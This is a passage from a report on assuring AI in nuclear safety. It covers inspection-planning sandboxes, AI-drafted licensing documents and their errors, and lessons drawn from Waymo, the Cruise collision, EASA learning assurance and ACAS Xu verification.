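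Participants discussed workers' fears of being replaced and losing skills. They thought the industry's long study of how operators make decisions could help set expectations for AI. They also saw a legal problem if regulators could see the same live data as the operator. Suppose both see an alert on Friday, the operator decides to wait until Monday, and a pipe leaks on Sunday. The operator remains responsible for the plant, but people will ask why the regulator did nothing. Any agreement to share data should therefore say whether the regulator is expected to watch it.

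The NEA's report recommends working groups to write good-practice guidance on verification, the practical boundaries of AI, residual risk and training. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* describes a further meeting in Korea in May 2026, with about 40 participants from eight countries.

### Adding an inspection or cancelling one

The British regulators' 2023 sandbox had already considered a hypothetical AI system for a slower kind of monitoring, which checks whether a plant's structures will hold. The system would help decide what people should inspect, whereas the weld models analyse images of a weld that has already been chosen.

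ONR and the Environment Agency distinguish two roles for AI in planning inspections. As an advisor, it recommends what to inspect. As a supervisor, it can also rule inspections out. For example, a plant might plan to inspect 40 places during a shutdown. If an advisor wrongly adds five, workers waste time and may receive some extra radiation. A growing crack may go unseen until a later shutdown if a supervisor wrongly cancels five. The argument for accepting this risk is that cancelling inspections could free inspectors for more useful work or spare them an unnecessary radiation dose.

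At present, a panel considers inspection reports and decides what to do. Participants described three ways to add AI. It could give the panel its own interpretation of the reports, bypass the panel but make decisions that people can review, or monitor continuously and make decisions that nobody reviews. Participants expected human experts to keep making the most significant decisions at first. They also suggested that one panel member represent the AI in discussions, so that the others could ask that person about its training data and known weaknesses.

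The regulators recommend introducing AI in phases, first as an advisor on equipment with no safety significance. A plant could run it alongside a fixed model or a different AI and compare the results. Participants warned that failures might still be hard to identify. Agreement between the two systems proves little if there are few defects to find, as with the double reading at Ringhals.

A separate workshop discussed how far a safety case could rely on machine learning for components of different importance. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument for the most important components. For components one level below, participants thought AI could help optimise safety margins if engineers treated its uncertainty conservatively. But participants in the main exercise had found it difficult to define how conservative an AI's output is, so engineers would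 need to add margin from another source.

Where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise assuming that the AI component's probability of failure is 1. This makes the supervisor role very hard to justify for an important pipe. If the safety case assumes that the AI is wrong, it needs another reason why the cancelled inspection was unnecessary, and the operator could have used that reason to cancel it without AI.

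Participants wanted staff to distrust the AI at first and challenge its output, but recognised that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. An inspector who adds an unnecessary inspection against the AI's advice should need less justification than one who cancels an inspection the AI recommended.

### Assistants for plant records

On 18 August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups announced the "fleetwide availability" of the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Nvidia backs the product and that member plants can use it to search large collections of documents. The announcement does not show how many staff use NIVA or how often it is right.

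World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other deals with operating experience (records of what has happened at other plants). According to iGrow News, Constellation tested NIVA in a six-month pilot, and Atomic Canyon plans to try a troubleshooting feature later in 2026.

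An earlier product from the same company began at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), a plant executive estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records, roughly the work of seven or eight people. She called the tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now".

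Other software sorts condition reports, which staff write when they notice a problem. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* explains that these problems range from broken office chairs to leaks, and that experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing the reports. It puts the cost to the industry at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Idaho National Laboratory developed a tool called MIRACLE to automate some of this work, and the American company Nuclearn sells software for the same purpose.

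Suppose a plant receives 10,000 condition reports a year, 200 of which matter to safety. If the software recognises 98 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, staff read 1,176 reports instead of 10,000 but miss four important ones. If a shift manager still reads every new report for urgent problems, those four probably concern slower problems, such as a valve that sticks a little more each month. The 98 per cent is also difficult to measure. Reuters Events describes manual sorting as subjective, so a model trained on past decisions may learn the reviewers' mistakes and still score well when tested against such decisions.

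Assurance for these assistants relies first on keeping them away from plant equipment. They search or sort documents, and people decide what to do. An assistant can still have an indirect effect on safety, in the terms of ISO/IEC TR 5469, if a technician follows its answer. For example, if it gives the wrong torque for a bolt and the technician uses it, the joint could leak.

As a second safeguard, NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Checking the cited documents works well against invented facts, but less well when a real source is out of date or applies to a different reactor. It cannot reveal omissions. If ten past events are relevant and the assistant finds eight, the user can check all eight citations and still not know about the other two.

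Plants could measure this by asking the assistant questions for which experienced engineers already know the relevant records, and counting how many of those records it finds. They should include questions for which no relevant record exists, because a tool that always returns something may mislead people most in those cases.

### A licensing chapter in one day

The US Department of Energy has gone further and tried using AI to draft part of a reactor licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) said on 26 March that Gordian, a tool made by the company Everstar, produced a 208-page document in one day, a task that would normally take a team four to six weeks. Idaho and Argonne national laboratories and Microsoft also took part.

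According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document was only chapter 5 of an application, and the reactor was a generic high-temperature gas reactor that nobody was seeking to build. Experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis for it in the department's format, and Gordian converted this into the NRC's format. The experiment therefore tested how well Gordian could convert an existing analysis, which should be easier than writing a new one.

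Gordian retrieves relevant passages from its source documents, then generates text from them. Experts wrote instructions that require it to cite sources, follow the NRC's requirements for each section and check its own work. The department says the tool identified information missing from the sources.

One expert reviewed the result and considered it consistent with a "Revision 0" document, an initial version that engineers would expect to revise. The department's announcement describes the output as "computed and verified, not inferred", but a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed to improve at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Citations alone would not catch this error, because the wrong number can still appear in the cited source. For example, if a source gives an operating range of up to 700 degrees and a safety limit of 900, a draft could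 cite that source while giving 900 as the normal maximum.

The department plans a pilot using approved safety documents and a tool to help reviewers resolve discrepancies. It is also developing a scoring scheme and an AI reviewer that would compare drafts with NRC guidance. An AI reviewer could quickly find missing headings and contradictory numbers, but its approval would add less confidence if it made the same errors as the drafting model.

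Comparing one day with six weeks exaggerates the saving, because the one day covers only generation. A different experiment at Idaho gives a better idea of the total. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used a Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a safety document for a hypothetical reactor at a test facility. Safety analysts estimated, without a timed comparison, that starting from the draft would save about 50 per cent of the time needed to write the document by hand.

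The department also cites a study suggesting that AI could cut both writing and regulatory review times by up to half. That wording matches a white paper in which NRIC, the National Reactor Innovation Center at Idaho, proposed the evaluation. The reduction is a hope for the whole system, and the experiment did not measure regulatory review time.

### Whether reviewers can catch the mistakes

An expert could easily recognise some errors in the Idaho draft. The draft mentioned an output of 600 megawatts of heat, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which the gas-cooled design did not rely on. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the AI agents.

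Another error looked much more plausible. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a specified pressure, but the tool wrote 10,500. Either figure could be right for some building, so a reviewer can't catch the error from general knowledge and has to check the design document.

The Microsoft tool used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because the government's secure cloud did not yet offer newer ones. Sinha Roy and colleagues therefore gave two more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same task for one section. Both reported the leakage limit correctly. The average scores on a five-point scale were 2.5 for the Microsoft tool, 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 still left out the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

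The section with the perfect score may also contain a problem. It says that shutdown system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning that the reactor shuts down when at least two of four measuring channels signal a shutdown, but then lists only three channels. A system with four channels still works if two fail, but one with three can tolerate only one failure. There may be a fourth channel elsewhere, or the design documents may be inconsistent. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote the passage as an example of good technical detail and do not mention the mismatch. As models improve, reviewers may find fewer errors, but the remaining ones are likely to be like this one.

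Changing the tool's settings did not remove the need to check its drafts. The Microsoft tool divides source documents into passages and uses those it rates as relevant. When the researchers set a low threshold for relevance, the draft included features that are common at nuclear sites but had no clear basis in the documents. When they set it to the maximum, the draft left out details such as wind and snow loads. The tool also could not read tables or images, which contained many of the parameters the analysts expected to see.

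Neither experiment reports how many errors reviewers miss. If each of the 208 pages contained five checkable technical statements, and about 1 per cent of them were wrong, the document would have about ten errors among 1,040 statements for reviewers to catch.

| Share of errors the reviewer finds | Errors left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
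| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Checking every statement against its source would take about 35 hours at two minutes each, so a thorough review is possible and still takes much less than four weeks. A reviewer with only one eight-hour day has 28 seconds per statement and will have to rely on whether it sounds right. That reviewer is most likely to miss the plausible errors, and a second reviewer may well miss the same ones.

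People make mistakes in documents they write themselves, so a fair trial would measure errors in both AI drafts and human drafts. Researchers could plant errors in both and count how many the reviewers found. If a reviewer found 16 of 20 planted errors and eight real ones, the draft probably had about ten real errors, with two still to find. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, so a wrong leakage limit would be a better test than a misspelt word.

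### Whether writing the document is part of the safety work

Critics object that a safety document could be entirely accurate and still not serve its purpose. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that using generative AI in nuclear licensing oversimplifies the process. Both support nuclear energy. In AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants*, Guerra says that nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on understanding what has gone wrong. Producing documents faster may therefore reduce the time people spend on the work that makes a plant safe.

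AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that language models are often inaccurate, invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even very small errors could have catastrophic consequences. The accuracy argument is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot's general error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of a tool that works from supplied documents and whose output experts review. A wrong number in a draft would also have to get past the engineers, the regulator and the plant's layers of protection before it hurt anyone. The argument about understanding remains even if models become much more accurate.

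Bloomfield (2026) develops that argument further in *Understanding*, saying that the original purpose of a safety case was to demonstrate and communicate understanding. The people who decide whether to run a plant must understand its risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. An engineer who writes an argument about a cooling system has to work out whether the backup pump is independent of the main one, and may discover that both depend on the same electrical supply. A reviewer who receives a finished, fluent paragraph may never ask whether the pumps are independent.

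Bloomfield adds that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. He suggests "designed friction", deliberate pauses and questions that make reviewers work through the reasoning. An organisation could give reviewers plausible but flawed AI output, ask them to retell a formal argument in their own words, or see whether they can defend it without the AI.

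His paper is preliminary. The evidence he cites that AI assistance can weaken understanding comes from programming, not nuclear safety, and he has not yet run trials of his proposals. He does not reject automation. He has worked on software that assembles safety cases from reusable theories, and suggests that it could reduce errors and let reviewers concentrate on whether the theories apply.

The Department of Energy says that experts design the work and validate the result, while AI only speeds up the steps in between. Quartz similarly reports that the Idaho and Microsoft tool drafts documents but does not make safety judgments. The department also sees an advantage in using AI to find gaps and inconsistencies in source documents that human reviewers might miss several times. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that Nicholas Buggs, a technology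 official at the NRC, told a symposium that experts are "always validating" AI output.

This reply is convincing for some documents. An engineer learns very little by copying a site's rainfall figures into a new format, and the analysts who wrote the original safety analysis for the Gordian experiment had already worked through the issues. The reply is less convincing for a hazard analysis, where much of the value comes from people arguing about what could go wrong. The Idaho team also reports as an advantage that people who were not nuclear safety specialists produced its draft. That is useful if specialists then rework the draft, but it also shows that a team can now produce a plausible safety chapter without understanding the plant.

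A company could accordingly let AI draft descriptions and convert formats, but have engineers write the hazard analysis and main safety arguments before they see an AI version. The AI could then look for gaps in what they wrote. This would save less time, but the engineers would have to form their own view first.

The division will be hard to maintain under pressure. Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* reports that the United States now allows at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design. Faster drafting could leave more of that time for review, or it could lead companies to submit longer documents. In September 2026 the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*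 reports that a new strategy is expected within months.

RegLab's programme for 2026 and 2027 includes the use of AI in preparing safety cases. That exercise would be a good place to run the trial with planted errors, using both regulators and plant engineers as reviewers.

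## Driverless cars and aircraft

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and their main operator, Waymo, publishes its crash figures. Aviation is at an earlier stage. AI supports many airline operations, but according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, manufacturers must meet certification requirements written for conventional software before AI can do more than support human decisions. Aircraft makers therefore depend much more than taxi operators on controlling how they develop a model, because taxi operators can check their safety arguments against experience on the road.

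### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, uses a safety case to explain how it decides that its system is safe enough to drive without a human. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the approach as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving and the running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each of these layers. It also assesses whether the claims, arguments and evidence are credible. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that staff monitor the cars after release to check whether they meet the measures managers used to approve the release.

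One of Waymo's tests before release compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the hazard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) requires the software to do about as well as this driver or better in each group of scenarios and for each kind of road user.

The grouping exposes weaknesses that a good average could conceal. Suppose the model driver avoids 80 per cent of collisions with cars and 80 per cent of collisions with cyclists, while the software avoids 90 per cent and 60 per cent. In a test with nine cars for every cyclist, the software would avoid 87 per cent overall and look better than the model driver, but it would fail on cyclists. The method still depends on which scenarios Waymo includes and how realistic its model driver is.

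### Waymo's crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police reports and official estimates of the distance people drive. This human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The method comes from a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

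| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. A fleet that would average almost nine serious crashes over the same distance could have had only three by chance.

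The intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which is the weaker part of the comparison. People do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark using a national estimate that 32 per cent of them go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo accepts that under-reporting may differ between cities.

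The location of the human benchmark matters even more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66 per cent below the Phoenix one. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, which could bias the result in either direction, depending on when its cars are busiest.

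Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, and lists cases without a report as unknown. Three more confirmed cases would double the total, but the reduction would still be about 90 per cent. None of these weaknesses comes close to explaining the whole difference.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study by Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, does account for the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

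The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports. This can show which types of crash are typical of driverless cars, but not how often they happen. For example, rear-end collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and about 17 per cent of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has only about half as many per mile as the benchmark. They make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes because it has reduced other types even more. It has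 had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark.

### Why mileage is slow evidence

Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record shows much about them. If a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

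e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. If that rate is simplified to 1, a driverless fleet would need to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. It would need about 474 million miles if it had one fatal crash, and 630 million if it had two.

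Like the weld models, a fleet that is safer than the target can easily fail this test. If its true rate of fatal crashes is half that of human drivers, it has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without one. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would fail almost half the time.

A developer with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 60 years to drive 300 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that rate, it would take about 18 months to drive 300 million. But the company changes its software, and the total includes miles driven by older versions. If an update made one rare manoeuvre dangerous, the crash rate over all those miles would barely change at first.

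A firm can get an answer sooner by measuring an outcome that is more common than deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches them by driving about 14 million miles without one. To draw a conclusion about deaths, the firm must assume that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. This is plausible for most crashes, but an unusual failure at high speed could add several deaths while hardly affecting the number of injuries.

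### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

A firm can measure a vehicle's safety record on the road only after launch, so it needs a good argument for the vehicle's safety beforehand. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics and common pitfalls that the case should address, including maintenance, sensor faults and unusual behaviour by other road users. It calls for independent assessment but does not set an acceptable crash rate.

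Its most useful idea for other industries is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a firm claims that its car detects pedestrians from at least 30 metres away in clear conditions. The firm could count how often the car first detects someone at a shorter distance with nothing blocking the view. If the number rises, the firm knows that the claim is failing, possibly long before anyone is hurt.

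ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI components in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a system that works as designed but was not designed well enough, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, usually nothing has malfunctioned, so the failure falls under ISO 21448.

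ISO/PAS 8800 guides developers through setting safety requirements for the AI, managing its data, testing it and monitoring it in use. It covers much of the same material as AMLAS but fits into standards that car engineers already follow. A firm could use it for the pedestrian detector and UL 4600 for the safety case covering the whole car, its remote staff and its garages. Using both documents would still not reveal a hazard that nobody on the team thinks of.

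### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the taxi was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state in which it should pose little danger, such as being parked at the side of the road. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the failure through the software, which did not detect that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit and then lost track of her. It planned the final manoeuvre without taking into account that the taxi had just run someone over, even though her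 legs were partly in view of one of the taxi's cameras.

A safety case might reasonably claim that a car should move out of traffic after a minor collision, such as one that scrapes a door. Applying that claim to every collision assumes that nobody is trapped under the car. Engineers could test this assumption by putting a dummy under a stationary car and checking whether the software refuses to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also suggests that, after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to move. That rule would have to apply whenever the software cannot account for everyone nearby, because the Cruise taxi had lost track of the person it hit. The drawback is that the car would block a lane for a few minutes.

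Cruise also handled information about the accident badly. Contractors on the remote assistance team seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer the dragging to regulators. California suspended its driverless permits later that month, many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. A safety case that covers operations should specify who preserves the video after an accident, who watches all of it, and how soon the regulator receives it.

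Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which included a technical analysis of the software. Both reports excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. Readers can therefore learn what the taxi did and how managers dealt with regulators, but not why the company's safety process allowed a car to pull over without checking underneath. A nuclear operator investigating an AI accident should also examine its own safety case.

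### Learning assurance for aircraft

An aircraft cannot pull over as a car can, and regulators want most of the safety evidence before a system flies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA explains how this approach would apply to AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. The process is W-shaped, like two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers design, train and test the model. In the second, they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again.

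Suppose a company is developing a model that finds the runway in camera images to help a pilot land. The company would take the following steps.

1. The developers define the operational design domain, meaning the range of conditions the model has to handle, such as distance, angle of approach, light and rain. They also set requirements for the model and its data.
2. They collect and label images, check that these represent the domain, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. For a safety-related use, no image in the test set may appear in the other two.
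3. They choose a type of model and set acceptable levels of error. They also estimate how much worse the model could perform on new images than it did in development. EASA does not currently accept models that continue to learn in service.
4. They train the model, try it on the validation images and repeat until it performs well enough.
5. They run it on the test images and check how it responds to sensor noise, fog, images from outside the domain, and inputs deliberately chosen to fool it. If a poor result leads them to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set.
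6. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and repeat the tests there. EASA says graphics processors, which developers often use to run neural networks, will need specific guidance.
7. They confirm that the data and tests covered the whole domain, then verify the complete system by conventional methods.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, give almost 10 million combinations. EASA wants the final evaluation to cover all pairs of conditions, which in this example means 1,125 pairs of ranges, and each image covers 45 of them. However, the model might fail only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the markings are worn. There are 15,000 such groups of three, and tests designed around pairs may miss many of them.

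Estimating performance on new images is also difficult. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory for the largest likely gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in use:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complex the type of model is, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If *d* and *N* are both 1 million and *δ* is 5 per cent, the bound is 0.83. This is useless as a guarantee, because a model that was wrong about 2 per cent of its training images could be wrong about 85 per cent of new ones. Reducing the bound to about 0.03 would take 10 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for large neural networks.

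Developers can instead use separate test data to calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. With 15,000 independent test images, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is no more than 1 percentage point above the measured one. If the model made no mistakes, the 3/n rule would put its error rate below one in 5,000. That is still far from what aviation regulators require, which is that failures that could destroy an airliner happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The pilot and the other instruments would have to provide the rest of the protection.

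### Draft rules and a draft standard

EASA's process is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not responded to them by September, and that a second proposal will adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

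A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, is writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the standard uses the same W-shaped process and relies heavily on DO-178C and DO-254, the established standards for aircraft software and hardware. Regulators are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, so manufacturers could follow it to show that they meet the rules.

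The committee opened the draft of ED-324 for consultation on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. Supporting papers on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Developers are already working with the drafts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), for example, cites both the consultation version of ED-324 and EASA's concept paper.

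### A neural network for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, shows how much a mathematical proof can contribute. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. In a research prototype, neural networks trained to imitate the table reduced about 2 gigabytes of data to less than 3 megabytes.

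The prototype consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn because there is no conflict.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used the program Reluplex to check whether the networks satisfied written rules. Unlike a test, the program covers every input within a stated range. Under one rule, a network must not report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program proved this for all 42 networks to which the rule applied. It also found an input for which a network violated a different rule, about what it may advise when the two aircraft are at very different altitudes.

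The first proof applies only when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. At that speed, they cross the 300-foot range in less than a sixth of a second. The proof does not cover the advice given ten seconds earlier, when a turn would be much more useful. EASA similarly observes that formal methods currently seem limited to local evaluations.

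ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case. Each network has only five inputs, and engineers can check its answers against the original table. A runway image has many thousands of pixels, and nobody can write an exact rule for which ones show a runway. The approach would be better suited to a nuclear model that imitates an existing physics calculation than to one that looks for people in a shielded cell.

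### What nuclear firms can use

Nuclear firms can't use Waymo's statistical method because they have too few machines. By the 3/n rule, showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without such a failure. A thousand taxis running continuously would reach that in 30 hours, but one inspection robot working 1,000 hours a year would take 30 years, which is probably longer than it would stay in service.

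Waymo can also combine results from many cars because the cars and their software are similar. Nuclear ponds, vaults and gloveboxes differ, often because different people built them decades apart. Buying a standard robot or camera would help, but its surroundings would still differ from one installation to another. EASA warns that a function approved for one airport may need a new approval at another. A robot moved from one fuel pond to another may also need a new approval.

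Nuclear sites could much more easily copy the practice of recording exposure, meaning how much work a system does. Waymo's crash counts are useful because the company also publishes how many miles its cars drive. A nuclear site could record how many films a model reads, how many waste items it sorts or how many hours a robot runs, along with every error that staff discover. Several sites using the same model could pool these figures if they agreed on what counts as an error. They would also need the same figures for people doing the work by hand. The record of error-free manual waste sorting does not include them.

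Learning assurance transfers well to nuclear systems because its steps don't require a fleet, and a nuclear developer who follows AMLAS would already carry out most of them.

Not all nuclear plants have a safe state to fall back on. The source in the shielded cell can stay locked, but a reactor's fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown, and a stopped robot may need retrieving. The Cruise collision is a reason to analyse the move to a safe state as a possible hazard, especially when the system may no longer be tracking its surroundings correctly.

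A British nuclear operator would also need more than a comparison with the average human, because it must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under that rule, a driverless car company could not use a good overall crash record to justify omitting a short wait for remote confirmation if the wait would prevent a dragging accident.

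## How firms understand and organise the work

Waymo writes its driving software, tests it and runs the taxis, so it holds most of the evidence about its cars. Nuclear firms more often divide the work. An operator may buy a model from one supplier, hire another to connect it to the plant, and pay a third to write the safety case. The evidence then passes between organisations with different skills and commercial interests, and the operator still has to understand it well enough to take responsibility for it.

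### What practitioners say holds them back

There does not appear to be a representative survey of how nuclear firms assure AI. Practitioners have mostly given their views at workshops, which attract people who are already interested.

In one workshop directly on this subject, the University of York and RAICo, the robotics collaboration, brought together people from Sellafield, UKAEA, the engineering firms Babcock and Cavendish, and the regulator. The workshop was linked to York's AID project, which is about a learned robot arm and began in 2024 (University of York, 2025). The participants wanted to know how much data is sufficient, how much failure is acceptable, what the evidence would cost and whether a regulator would approve the result.

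How much data a firm needs depends on how much failure it can accept. For the model in the shielded cell, the minimum was 29 trials without a miss for each of 36 combinations of conditions, or 1,044 in all. But a model that recognises 98 per cent of people would have almost no chance of passing all 36 tests. If the firm runs 129 trials per combination and allows up to seven misses in each, the confidence level is the same and the model has about an 85 per cent chance of passing them all. That requires 4,644 trials, which at three minutes each increases testing time from 52 hours to 232.

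Uncertainty about approval can stop a project before anyone collects this evidence. If the evidence costs £400,000 and an approved system would save £1 million, the project is worth starting only if the chance of approval is above 40 per cent. A manager who cannot estimate that chance may reject a good proposal. This is a strong reason to talk to the regulator before spending most of the money.

Practitioners disagree about how far regulation is to blame. In April 2025, Sellafield Ltd and the Nuclear Energy Agency held a workshop in Cumbria on new technology for decommissioning and waste. OECD NEA's *The Role of Innovation in the Nuclear Back-End* (2026) reports that the three greatest challenges in an audience poll, which had 91 responses, were funding, regulation and stakeholder engagement. The poll covered new technology in general, and participants included regulators and researchers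 as well as firms. Nicklas Tjernlund of the Swedish utility Vattenfall blamed rigid regulations and interpretations, not the regulator itself. Sellafield saw the perception of regulation as the problem, rather than regulation itself. A mistaken perception can persist because a firm that expects a refusal never submits the proposal that would test it.

*Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025) surveyed the industry about AI more broadly. An abstract published under the same title reports interest in cutting costs and human error, and concerns about transparency, explainability, workforce readiness and regulatory uncertainty. These answers help identify obstacles but do not show how many firms each one has stopped. Nuclear News' *Highlights from the 2025 ANS State of the Nuclear Workforce survey* (2026) describes a larger survey that had 899 respondents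 in October 2025, 89 per cent of them in the United States. Its published highlights cover jobs and the industry's prospects, not AI.

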